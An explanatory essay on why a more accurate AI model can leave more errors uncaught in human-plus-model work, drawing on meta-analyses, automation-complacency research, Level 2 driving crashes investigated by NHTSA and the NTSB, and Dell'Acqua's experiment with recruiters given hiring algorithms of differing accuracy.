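# When a more capable model makes the human-plus-model system less safe

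## How a better model can leave more errors uncaught

A human-plus-model system is a person and an AI model that together produce one decision or piece of work, such as a doctor reading a scan that a program has marked, or a programmer approving code that an AI agent wrote. Safety depends on how the two perform together, but developers mostly test the model by itself. When the model's score goes up, the pair's results often improve too. But people also check a better tool less or give it more work, and sometimes more errors get through than before.

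### Three comparisons

To judge whether the AI helps, researchers can compare the human-model pair with the same person using a weaker model, the person alone, or the model alone. Only the first comparison directly tests whether a better model can make the pair less safe, and they have run it the least.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared human-AI pairs with the person alone and with the AI alone. On average, the pair beat the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which they call "augmentation", but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so there was no "synergy". In one of their examples, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the pair 69%, so the pair was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points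 worse than the AI alone. With bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair reached 90%. These figures don't show what would happen if the 73% program were replaced with an 85% one.

The pattern also holds for newer software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found an average gain of 0.53 over the person alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. These averages come from rather artificial conditions, though. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials. That gives people little chance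 to learn where the AI fails or to grow careless with it, so the averages could be biased in either direction.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models, or none. Having any model raised the graded quality of their work from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale. The quality of the models' unaided output climbed steadily with training compute, but the quality of the assisted work stayed flat, although people finished about 8% faster for each year of model progress. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a similar result for two models that are now old. The small Llama-3.1-8B added 16 percentage points to people's performance and the much stronger GPT-4o added 24, with overlapping margins of error. Neither experiment shows a better model doing harm, but both show that much of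 a model's improvement can fail to carry over to the work people do with it.

### The joint error rate

Suppose the model is wrong on a share *e* of tasks, and the person notices and corrects a share *c* of those errors. Call *c* the catch rate. The joint error rate, the share of final results that are still wrong, is then

joint error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*)

| | Model errors per 100 tasks | Catch rate | Errors left per 100 tasks |
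|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Better model, same checking | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Better model, break-even | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Better model, less checking | 4 | 40% | 2.4 |

The better model makes errors 2.5 times less often, and the person misses 20% of the worse model's errors. If the person misses more than 50% of the better model's errors (2.5 times 20%), more errors go uncaught in total, and the pair is less safe than it was with the worse model.

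A catch rate of 40% is plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct outputs. The formula omits the errors people add when they overturn right answers. If a model is right 96 times in 100, a person who overturns 2% of its right answers adds 1.9 errors per 100, nearly as many as the misses in the break-even row.

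The catch rate can fall even if the person checks as carefully as before. Take the weaker model's ten errors, of which the person catches the eight easy ones. If the new model fixes six of those eight, four errors remain and the person catches two. The catch rate has dropped from 80% to 50%, but the joint error rate is still 2.0. The joint error rate rises only if the person misses errors they would once have caught, or the model makes new ones that are harder to see.

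*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that grows less rewarding the longer it lasts. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to clean up if it escapes. Catching it saves 590 minutes of later work, so checking is worth the time only while the error rate is above about 0.85% (5 divided by 590). For any model worse than that, a sensible person who knows the true error rate checks just enough to let errors through at 0.85%, whether the model is wrong on 30% of drafts or on 2%. A better model therefore speeds up the work without reducing the errors that get through, which is roughly what Merali saw. In a variant where the person stops at the first error found, better models even let slightly more through, with 0.84% escaping at a 2% error rate against 0.60% at 30%.

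A better model leads to large losses only when people overestimate its accuracy, as they do if their trust grows faster than its accuracy. In Lijo's model, someone who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does, and who still checks a little, lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. When the reviewers underestimated the error rate tenfold, they checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when they had the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none.

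*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how a better AI can make a worker less accurate even when she tries just as hard. In the paper's model, the worker weighs her own evidence together with the AI's. If both rest largely on the same facts and she treats them as independent, she counts those facts twice, and a stronger AI gives her more to double-count. The effect looks small. A worker who is right 76% of the time alone, and who shares nine tenths of the AI's evidence, drops to about 75% as the AI improves from useless to 65% accurate, then recovers as it improves further. The effect also depends on the worker trusting the AI enough. In the data that Kong and colleagues examined, people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust the overlap would have to exceed 85%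 before a better AI reduced accuracy.

### How many tasks, and how bad the errors

An error rate per 100 tasks doesn't account for the number of tasks. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates the number of undetected errors as the number of outputs, times the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If a better model halves the error rate and people triple their use of it, uncaught errors rise by half at a constant catch rate. The catch rate may also fall as volume grows. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant weaker patents.

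Wider use of the model raises the total number of errors only when the extra work is new or when people made fewer errors doing it alone. If people used to do that work themselves and got 10% of it wrong, moving it to a human-model pair that gets 2.4% wrong reduces errors at any volume.

A new model can leave fewer errors uncaught and still do more damage if one of those errors is severe enough. Lijo proposes a break-even test, under which a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth having only if an escaped error causes less than 600 minutes of lost time. This test works for errors of similar severity but is less useful for a rare catastrophe. Suppose an old human-model pair leaves 200 errors in 10,000 tasks, each losing an hour, and a new pair leaves 100, of which 99 lose an hour each and one loses 1,000 hours. The error rate halves,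 but the total loss rises from 200 hours to 1,099. A trial of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, so it would most likely show only an improvement. Showing with 95% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in 10,000 tasks would require checking about 30,000 results and finding none.

### Why people catch less

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine because it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual test, which is whether a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and misses a failure as a result. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. People also check less when other tasks compete for their attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Rarity by itself also seems to make people catch a smaller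 share of errors. In the labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets the rarer the targets were, and in one experiment they missed more than half when one item in ten was a target. When a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, its errors become rare targets for the people checking it.

Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than the available evidence supports. Unlike a complacent person, who does not check the advice, a biased person may check it, see evidence against it, and follow it anyway. The two problems overlap in practice. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition of automation bias, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers both omission errors (missing a problem because the machine did not flag it) and commission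 errors (acting on a wrong recommendation). The distinction still matters because giving people more time to check helps with complacency but may do nothing for bias.

Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and how often people do this varies widely. On questions where the model had low confidence, participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they did a poor job of telling good suggestions from bad ones. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the AI misled people in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they passed up correct help more often (3.9%). In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing default judgments, court rulings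 against a party that never responded, caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the person and AI together generally did better than either alone. These reviewers were checking a filing against a list of requirements, which probably makes a wrong answer easier to see than in open-ended work.

Careful people can still check the wrong things. A model's competence boundary separates the tasks it does correctly from those it gets wrong, and with language models this boundary is often hard to guess. When a model improves, users see it succeed at something hard and infer that it can do whatever looks easier. If they are wrong, they hand over tasks they should have kept. Lijo cites management consultants who used a model on a task chosen to lie just outside its abilities. They worked faster than colleagues without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Confidence scores could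 show users where the boundary is if they matched the model's true success rate and were lower on its wrong answers. Accuracy scores don't show how much of a model's work people need to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability.

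Finally, a better model's errors can be harder to catch because its writing is more fluent and persuasive. Naito notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read. Language models write readable text whether or not it is accurate. Clumsy wording, gaps in an argument and odd citations used to be clues that something was wrong. A better model makes fewer errors, but those that remain lack these clues and come with good explanations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites work on disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

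### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers knew much of this forty years ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and aircraft cockpits where designers thought the operator unreliable and automated as much of the routine work as they could. The operator was left to deal with whatever went wrong and to do the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are the hardest, and the operator now has the least practice at them.

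Bainbridge describes what operators lose when they monitor a plant instead of running it. Manual skill fades with disuse, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators also forget how the plant works, because people retain that knowledge by using it. They also lose their sense of what the process is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who must take over suddenly has minutes or seconds.

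Even a highly motivated operator cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear standard for judging them. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The same problem applies with some force to people who review the work of a model that knows more than they do.

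Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. A retrospective three decades later, *the ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have the same skills. A catch rate measured with those operators would have overestimated how many errors their successors would catch. The same applies to a new AI model tested with reviewers who learned the job before they had one.

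## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. The standards body SAE International classes such systems as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2. The driver stays responsible, so safety depends on how many of the car's mistakes the driver fails to correct in time.

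A Level 2 system recognises only some hazards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, explains in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) that the driver's main role becomes monitoring the automation. Monitoring is hard because a driver who sees a stopped truck has to work out whether the car has detected it too, which may mean waiting to find out, whereas someone driving by hand would just brake. Sometimes the car sounds an alert and hands back control, but it may also keep driving toward the truck without an alert.

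Drivers can be slow to take over from the automation. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving* (2016) cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 70 mph, a car covers 500 to 800 feet in five to eight seconds, and a third of a mile in 17 seconds. Even a driver who takes the wheel in time may not know what the surrounding traffic is doing.

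Better automation makes supervision harder because failures are further apart. Suppose someone drives 1,000 miles a month. If the car makes a dangerous mistake every 200 miles, the driver steps in about five times a month and stays in practice. If it makes one every 20,000 miles, the driver steps in about once every 20 months, and in between has the same monotonous job of watching as Bainbridge's plant operators.

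More automation also makes it easier for drivers to look away from the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, compared highly automated cars with cruise control that manages only speed and distance. With either system, drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of their situation than people driving by hand. But drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road to steer, while drivers of highly automated cars don't.

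### Google's test on its own employees

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, once built a hands-free highway driving system called AutoPilot. It gave the system to employees with long highway commutes, "dozens" of them according to Crider (2020). According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert and watch the road, and Google told them that cameras in the car would record them and that it would take the car away if they broke the rules.

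Cameras in Google's test cars showed people texting, putting on makeup and using a laptop. Business Insider reported that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said in Frankfurt that Google shut the project down after one driver fell asleep at about 55 mph. The test lasted a few weeks, in 2013 according to Business Insider or in 2011 and 2012 according to Consumer Reports. Krafcik told Consumer Reports that the better the technology gets, "the more likely the human behind the wheel is to check out". Google stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take control in dangerous situations (Arab News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, 2017) and worked on cars that need no driver.

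These employees knew about the cameras and could lose the car, so they had more reason to pay attention than most owners do. But Krafcik told the story while running a company that had committed to driverless cars. The examples show what some drivers did within weeks, but not how common this was or whether the same people would have been safer driving by hand.

### More automation in the laboratory

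Researchers who study how people work with machines predict that the more a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014.

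Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The work has four stages, in order: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the machine by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

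| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Performance after a failure suffered most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but at least two of the six did not measure such performance, so the figure rests on very few results. The same change occurs in cars between a blind-spot warning, which only informs the driver, and a Level 2 system, which chooses the steering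 and braking itself.

Rank correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. They also can't show whether people are worse off overall, because that depends on how often the machine fails. The experiments varied how much work the machine did rather than how accurate it was, while car makers usually increase both at once.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results apply to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and that those four gave little support to the predicted trade-off. They then tested this trade-off themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant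 simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, but they found no effect on workload or on how the crews performed when something failed.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working and could help the crew deal with it, so more help of this kind would hardly be expected to make the crew perform worse. They also objected that operators in the awareness test had to say which readings were important rather than what the readings currently were, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, acknowledge that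 the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack prediction.

The objection about the valve is strong. The experiment suggests that trained crews can use more automation without losing track of the plant, but it doesn't test whether they notice when the automation is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning are also right that students with a few hours' practice are a poor stand-in for a licensed crew, but they are probably a better stand-in for drivers. Most car owners have never practised an emergency takeover in a simulator, and they have no crew to notice what they miss.

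### Crashes with Autopilot and BlueCruise

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 that initial reports had linked to Tesla's Autopilot. According to its report *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

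For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA examined the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on whether they were paying attention.

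In another 111 crashes, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to, while the cruise control kept the car moving. This mistake could not happen in an ordinary car. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a highly capable system with weak checks on the driver, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the car and what it could do.

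These figures can't give a catch rate because NHTSA was looking at crashes, which leaves out drivers who looked up and braked in time. NHTSA also couldn't work out a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

The NTSB's 2026 investigation covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. In San Antonio, the driver kept glancing at the car's screen and looked up too briefly to notice a stopped car in his lane, which the vehicle ahead of him had just swerved around. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked.

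Ford told the NTSB that it does not expect the current generation of sensors to detect a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. The company therefore knew about this limit, but drivers would have struggled to learn of it from safety ratings. The Mach-E did well in the standard tests, but the US government's test of automatic braking for a stopped car went no faster than 25 mph, and the European one reached about 50 mph. A new US standard will require cars to avoid such collisions at up to 62 mph, and most vehicles must comply by September 2029.

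Regulators were still investigating both companies in 2026. Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations open in March. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the agency escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas that month over whether Full Self-Driving fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

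Individual crashes can be hard to interpret even when the car records data. In October 2026, Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* reported a death in which Tesla's partly redacted data showed that driver assistance was on. That alone doesn't show what caused the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (2026) reported a fatal Texas crash in which the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, so the recorded failure was not reduced attention to the road.

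### Has partial automation increased crashes?

Drivers who stop watching the road have caused deaths that an attentive driver could probably have prevented, but these deaths do not prove that partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar drivers in similar cars, with and without the extra automation.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared crash rates for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It compared cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. It focused on rear-end and lane-departure crashes on highways, where partial automation should help most. Crash rates were no lower with partial automation.

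Insurance claims also show no clear benefit from partial automation beyond that of crash-avoidance features. According to Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes*, Nissans with automatic braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and automatic braking accounted for a 13% reduction among BMWs and Minis. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats.

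But these studies could miss a substantial effect in either direction. According to Automotive Fleet, neither the claims nor the police reports show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. Suppose drivers use it for a tenth of their highway miles. If it doubled the crash rate while on, total highway crashes would rise by only 10%, and if it halved the rate, they would fall by only 5%. The cars are also old, and a result for a 2015 BMW can't show what happens when a much more capable system reaches the road in 2026.

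Reported crash counts are hard to compare across manufacturers. US manufacturers must report serious crashes that involve Level 2 systems, and between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. No other company reported more than 99. The NTSB thinks differences in reporting explain much of the gap, since Tesla's cars automatically send the company crash data and many other companies' cars do not. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

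Tesla makes a far more favourable claim, that Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than human drivers. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reported that US senators asked the company for proof in June 2026. A fair comparison would have to account for the age of the cars and the roads they drive on. Even then, it would show only whether drivers are safer with the system than without it, not whether they would be safer still with a less capable version that kept them watching the road.

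Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on attention as mixed, with glances away from the road increasing markedly in some studies but not all. Drivers may also look away mainly when they judge the road to be safe, which would limit the harm as long as they judge correctly.

### Monitoring the driver

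One remedy is to have the car monitor the driver and sound an alert when the driver's attention lapses. If the alert brings the driver's attention back before a hazard appears, the driver can still catch a high share of the automation's failures, even when those failures are rare. Many cars do this badly. IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

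The BlueCruise crashes show two ways such monitoring can fail. Ford's system timed how long the driver looked away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could spend most of a trip looking at the screen and never trigger an alert. The system also could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held up in front of the road. The NTSB wants Ford to add up short distractions over time and to detect phones in the driver's line of sight. It has also asked NHTSA to require effective monitoring in every new car with partial automation.

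Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in 2023 to strengthen its checks on drivers. Claims Journal describes 43 videos that NBC News found of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, including 17 from 2026. The videos don't show how common this is or whether it has become rarer since the recall. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who raised the videos with the government, also asked whether regulators had tested the safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat.

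Car makers can also leave the driver more to do. NHTSA found that Autopilot's steering resisted small corrections by the driver and then switched off. Other companies' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed automatically, so drivers could stay involved without losing the assistance. This fits the laboratory finding that people cope worse with failures once the machine chooses the actions. Neither driver monitoring nor leaving the driver more to do yet has strong evidence from crash rates. The NTSB bases its case for monitoring on flaws it found in crashes, on NHTSA's continuing research and on the stricter tests that IIHS and its European counterpart already use.

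### Taking the driver out

Falling attention isn't a problem in a fully driverless car because nobody has to catch the car's mistakes, so the joint error rate is the car's own error rate. The invented figures below show why a nearly driverless car can be less safe than either a worse car with an attentive driver or a car good enough to need no driver.

| | Miles between dangerous mistakes | Mistakes the driver catches | Miles between uncaught mistakes |
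|---|---|---|---|
| Early car, attentive driver | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Better car, equally attentive driver | 20,000 | 99.9% | 20,000,000 |
| Better car, less attentive driver | 20,000 | 95% | 400,000 |
| Better car, no driver | 20,000 | none | 20,000 |
| Driverless car that matches the early pair | 1,000,000 | none | 1,000,000 |

The better car makes 20 times fewer mistakes than the early one, but more mistakes still go uncaught if its driver catches fewer than 98% of them. Removing a driver who catches 95% of mistakes would make uncaught mistakes 20 times more frequent. To do without a driver safely, the company would have to make the better car 50 times more reliable even to match the early car and its driver. Until then, the car may be reliable enough that people stop watching it, but too unreliable to drive alone. Programmers who approve the actions of coding agents may face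 a similar problem.

A fully automated car avoids this problem only if it can handle trouble by itself, for example by stopping somewhere safe. If it can hand control to a passenger at a few seconds' notice, that passenger is even less prepared than a supervising driver. A remote operator who must step in within seconds would create much the same problem. Testing the car alone measures the safety of the whole system only when no person has to catch the car's mistakes.

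## Recruiters given a more accurate hiring algorithm

Car makers who improve a driving system usually also have it do more of the driving, so it's hard to tell which change affects the driver. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua kept the job the same and varied the accuracy of the algorithm's advice. He hired professional recruiters to screen job applications and gave each one a weaker algorithm, a better one, a perfect one or none.

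Economists had already suggested that such help might backfire. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a theory by Susan Athey and colleagues in which giving an AI too much authority makes people try less hard, for example when managers look for outstanding candidates. Dell'Acqua's theory concerns the AI's accuracy rather than its authority.

### When a recruiter stops checking

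Dell'Acqua's model has one recruiter, one algorithm and a candidate who is either good enough to interview or not. The algorithm gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* sets how precise that score is. When *a* is 1, good and bad candidates get the same spread of scores, so the score is useless. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores bunch up near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0. (The probability density is *a*·*s*^(*a*−1) for a good candidate and *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1) for a bad one.)

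The recruiter uses the score to work out the posterior, the probability that this candidate is good. She can then go with the more likely answer or study the application herself. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and studying the application subtracts *C*, which is less than 1/2. In the model, studying always leads to the right decision, so it is worth 1 − *C*. Going with the more likely answer is worth the probability that it is right. She therefore studies the application only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

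Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2, so she checks unless she is at least 80% sure. When *a* is 2, the posterior equals the score itself, and she accepts anyone above 0.8 and rejects anyone below 0.2 without looking further. A bad candidate scores above 0.8 with probability 0.2², or 4%, and a good candidate scores below 0.2 equally often. The pair is therefore wrong 4% of the time. The same steps for any *a* above 1 give

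joint error rate = (1 + 4^(1/(*a*−1)))^(−*a*)

| *a* | Algorithm alone is right | Decisions made without checking | Share of those that are wrong | Pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 14% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 10% | 96.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 61% | 7% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 5% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 2.5% | 97.8% |

When the algorithm is 65% accurate, the recruiter is seldom sure enough to skip an application, so she reads nine out of ten and gets almost everything right. When it is 82% accurate, she skips six out of ten. The algorithm is half as likely to be wrong about each application she skips, but she skips six times as many, so more errors get through. The recruiter and algorithm together do worst when the algorithm is about 80% accurate. Above that, she already skips most applications, so a better algorithm mainly reduces the errors among those she skips.

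The dip is shallow on the right-hand side. For algorithms that are 75% and 85% accurate, like the two imperfect ones in the experiment, the formula puts the pair's accuracy at 96.0% and 95.9%. Which algorithm makes the pair more accurate depends on the cost of effort, *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the pair is right 99.0% of the time with the weaker algorithm and 98.4% with the better one. If *C* is 0.3, the figures are 91.0% and 92.9%.

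The recruiter in this model knows exactly how good the algorithm is, and her payoff minus her effort rises from 0.84 to 0.88 as its accuracy goes from 75% to 82%. The employer loses because it wants correct decisions and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a different result by counting output. In its model, a worker with limited time can use the effort she saves on one project to take on another. A better AI always raises her total number of successes if she judges the AI correctly, and can lower it only if she overestimates the AI and cuts her effort too far.

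Dell'Acqua's dip also depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Suppose a recruiter who studies an application is right 90% of the time, and she considers the effort as bad as a 10-point loss of accuracy, so she still checks unless she is 80% sure. She and the algorithm together are then right 90.0% of the time with the 75% algorithm, 91.8% with the 82% one and 93.7% with the 88% one. A dip of about half a percentage point remains, but only among algorithms worse than 75%. Dell'Acqua is right that the tension would survive imperfect effort, but it becomes much less important.

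His second theorem, that a recruiter who underrates the algorithm makes better decisions, also assumes that checking never fails, so unnecessary checking can't do any harm. His experiment shows what happens when checking often fails.

### Three algorithms and 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year's experience in the field from an online freelancing platform. He paid them their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter screened 44 applications for a software engineering job and was told to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at maths, which an employer almost never does. Recruiters clicked on buttons to reveal parts of an application, and the website recorded their clicks and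 time.

The imperfect algorithms came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict maths ability from the same survey. The better algorithm was the best of these programs, and the weaker one combined two of middling quality. The perfect algorithm gave the true answer. Recruiters knew from the instructions roughly how accurate their algorithm was.

The recruiters screened four applications alone and then eight with the algorithm, learning after each whether they had decided correctly. The main analysis uses only the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback. It also excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. Dell'Acqua reports that including the 19 gives consistent results. The table adds the estimated effect of each algorithm to the average for recruiters without one.

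| | No algorithm | Weaker algorithm | Better algorithm | Perfect algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone is right | – | about 75% | about 85% | 100% |
| Recruiter follows it | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiter is right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

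Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent 60% longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click significantly more, so they looked at about the same information for longer. They may have been thinking harder or puzzling over advice they didn't trust. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent about as long as those with no algorithm, so judging by time alone, they were about as attentive as recruiters working without one.

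Recruiters given the weaker algorithm made the right decision one percentage point more often, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). Their advantage was significant only on the confidence-weighted score, and barely (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and early accuracy). That score uses recruiters' ratings of their own confidence and runs from 1, for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence, to 10, for a right one made with extreme confidence. Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance. The confidence-weighted score can rise without any change in who gets an interview. Such a rise could help an employer who sends doubtful cases to a second recruiter, but would make little difference to one who simply acts on the decisions.

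According to the study's abstract, recruiters with the weaker algorithm learned to work with it and improved. In the 32 applications that counted, their lead over recruiters with no algorithm was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second, so any learning must have happened before these applications.

Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker algorithm's advantage to experienced recruiters. They beat experienced recruiters who had no algorithm by 3.1 points when using the weaker algorithm and by 1.0 point when using the better one. Less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points from the weaker algorithm and 2.5 points from the better one. It makes sense that experts would have more to add when an algorithm is poor. But only 49 of the recruiters counted as less experienced, about a dozen for each version of the experiment, which is too few to say much about them.

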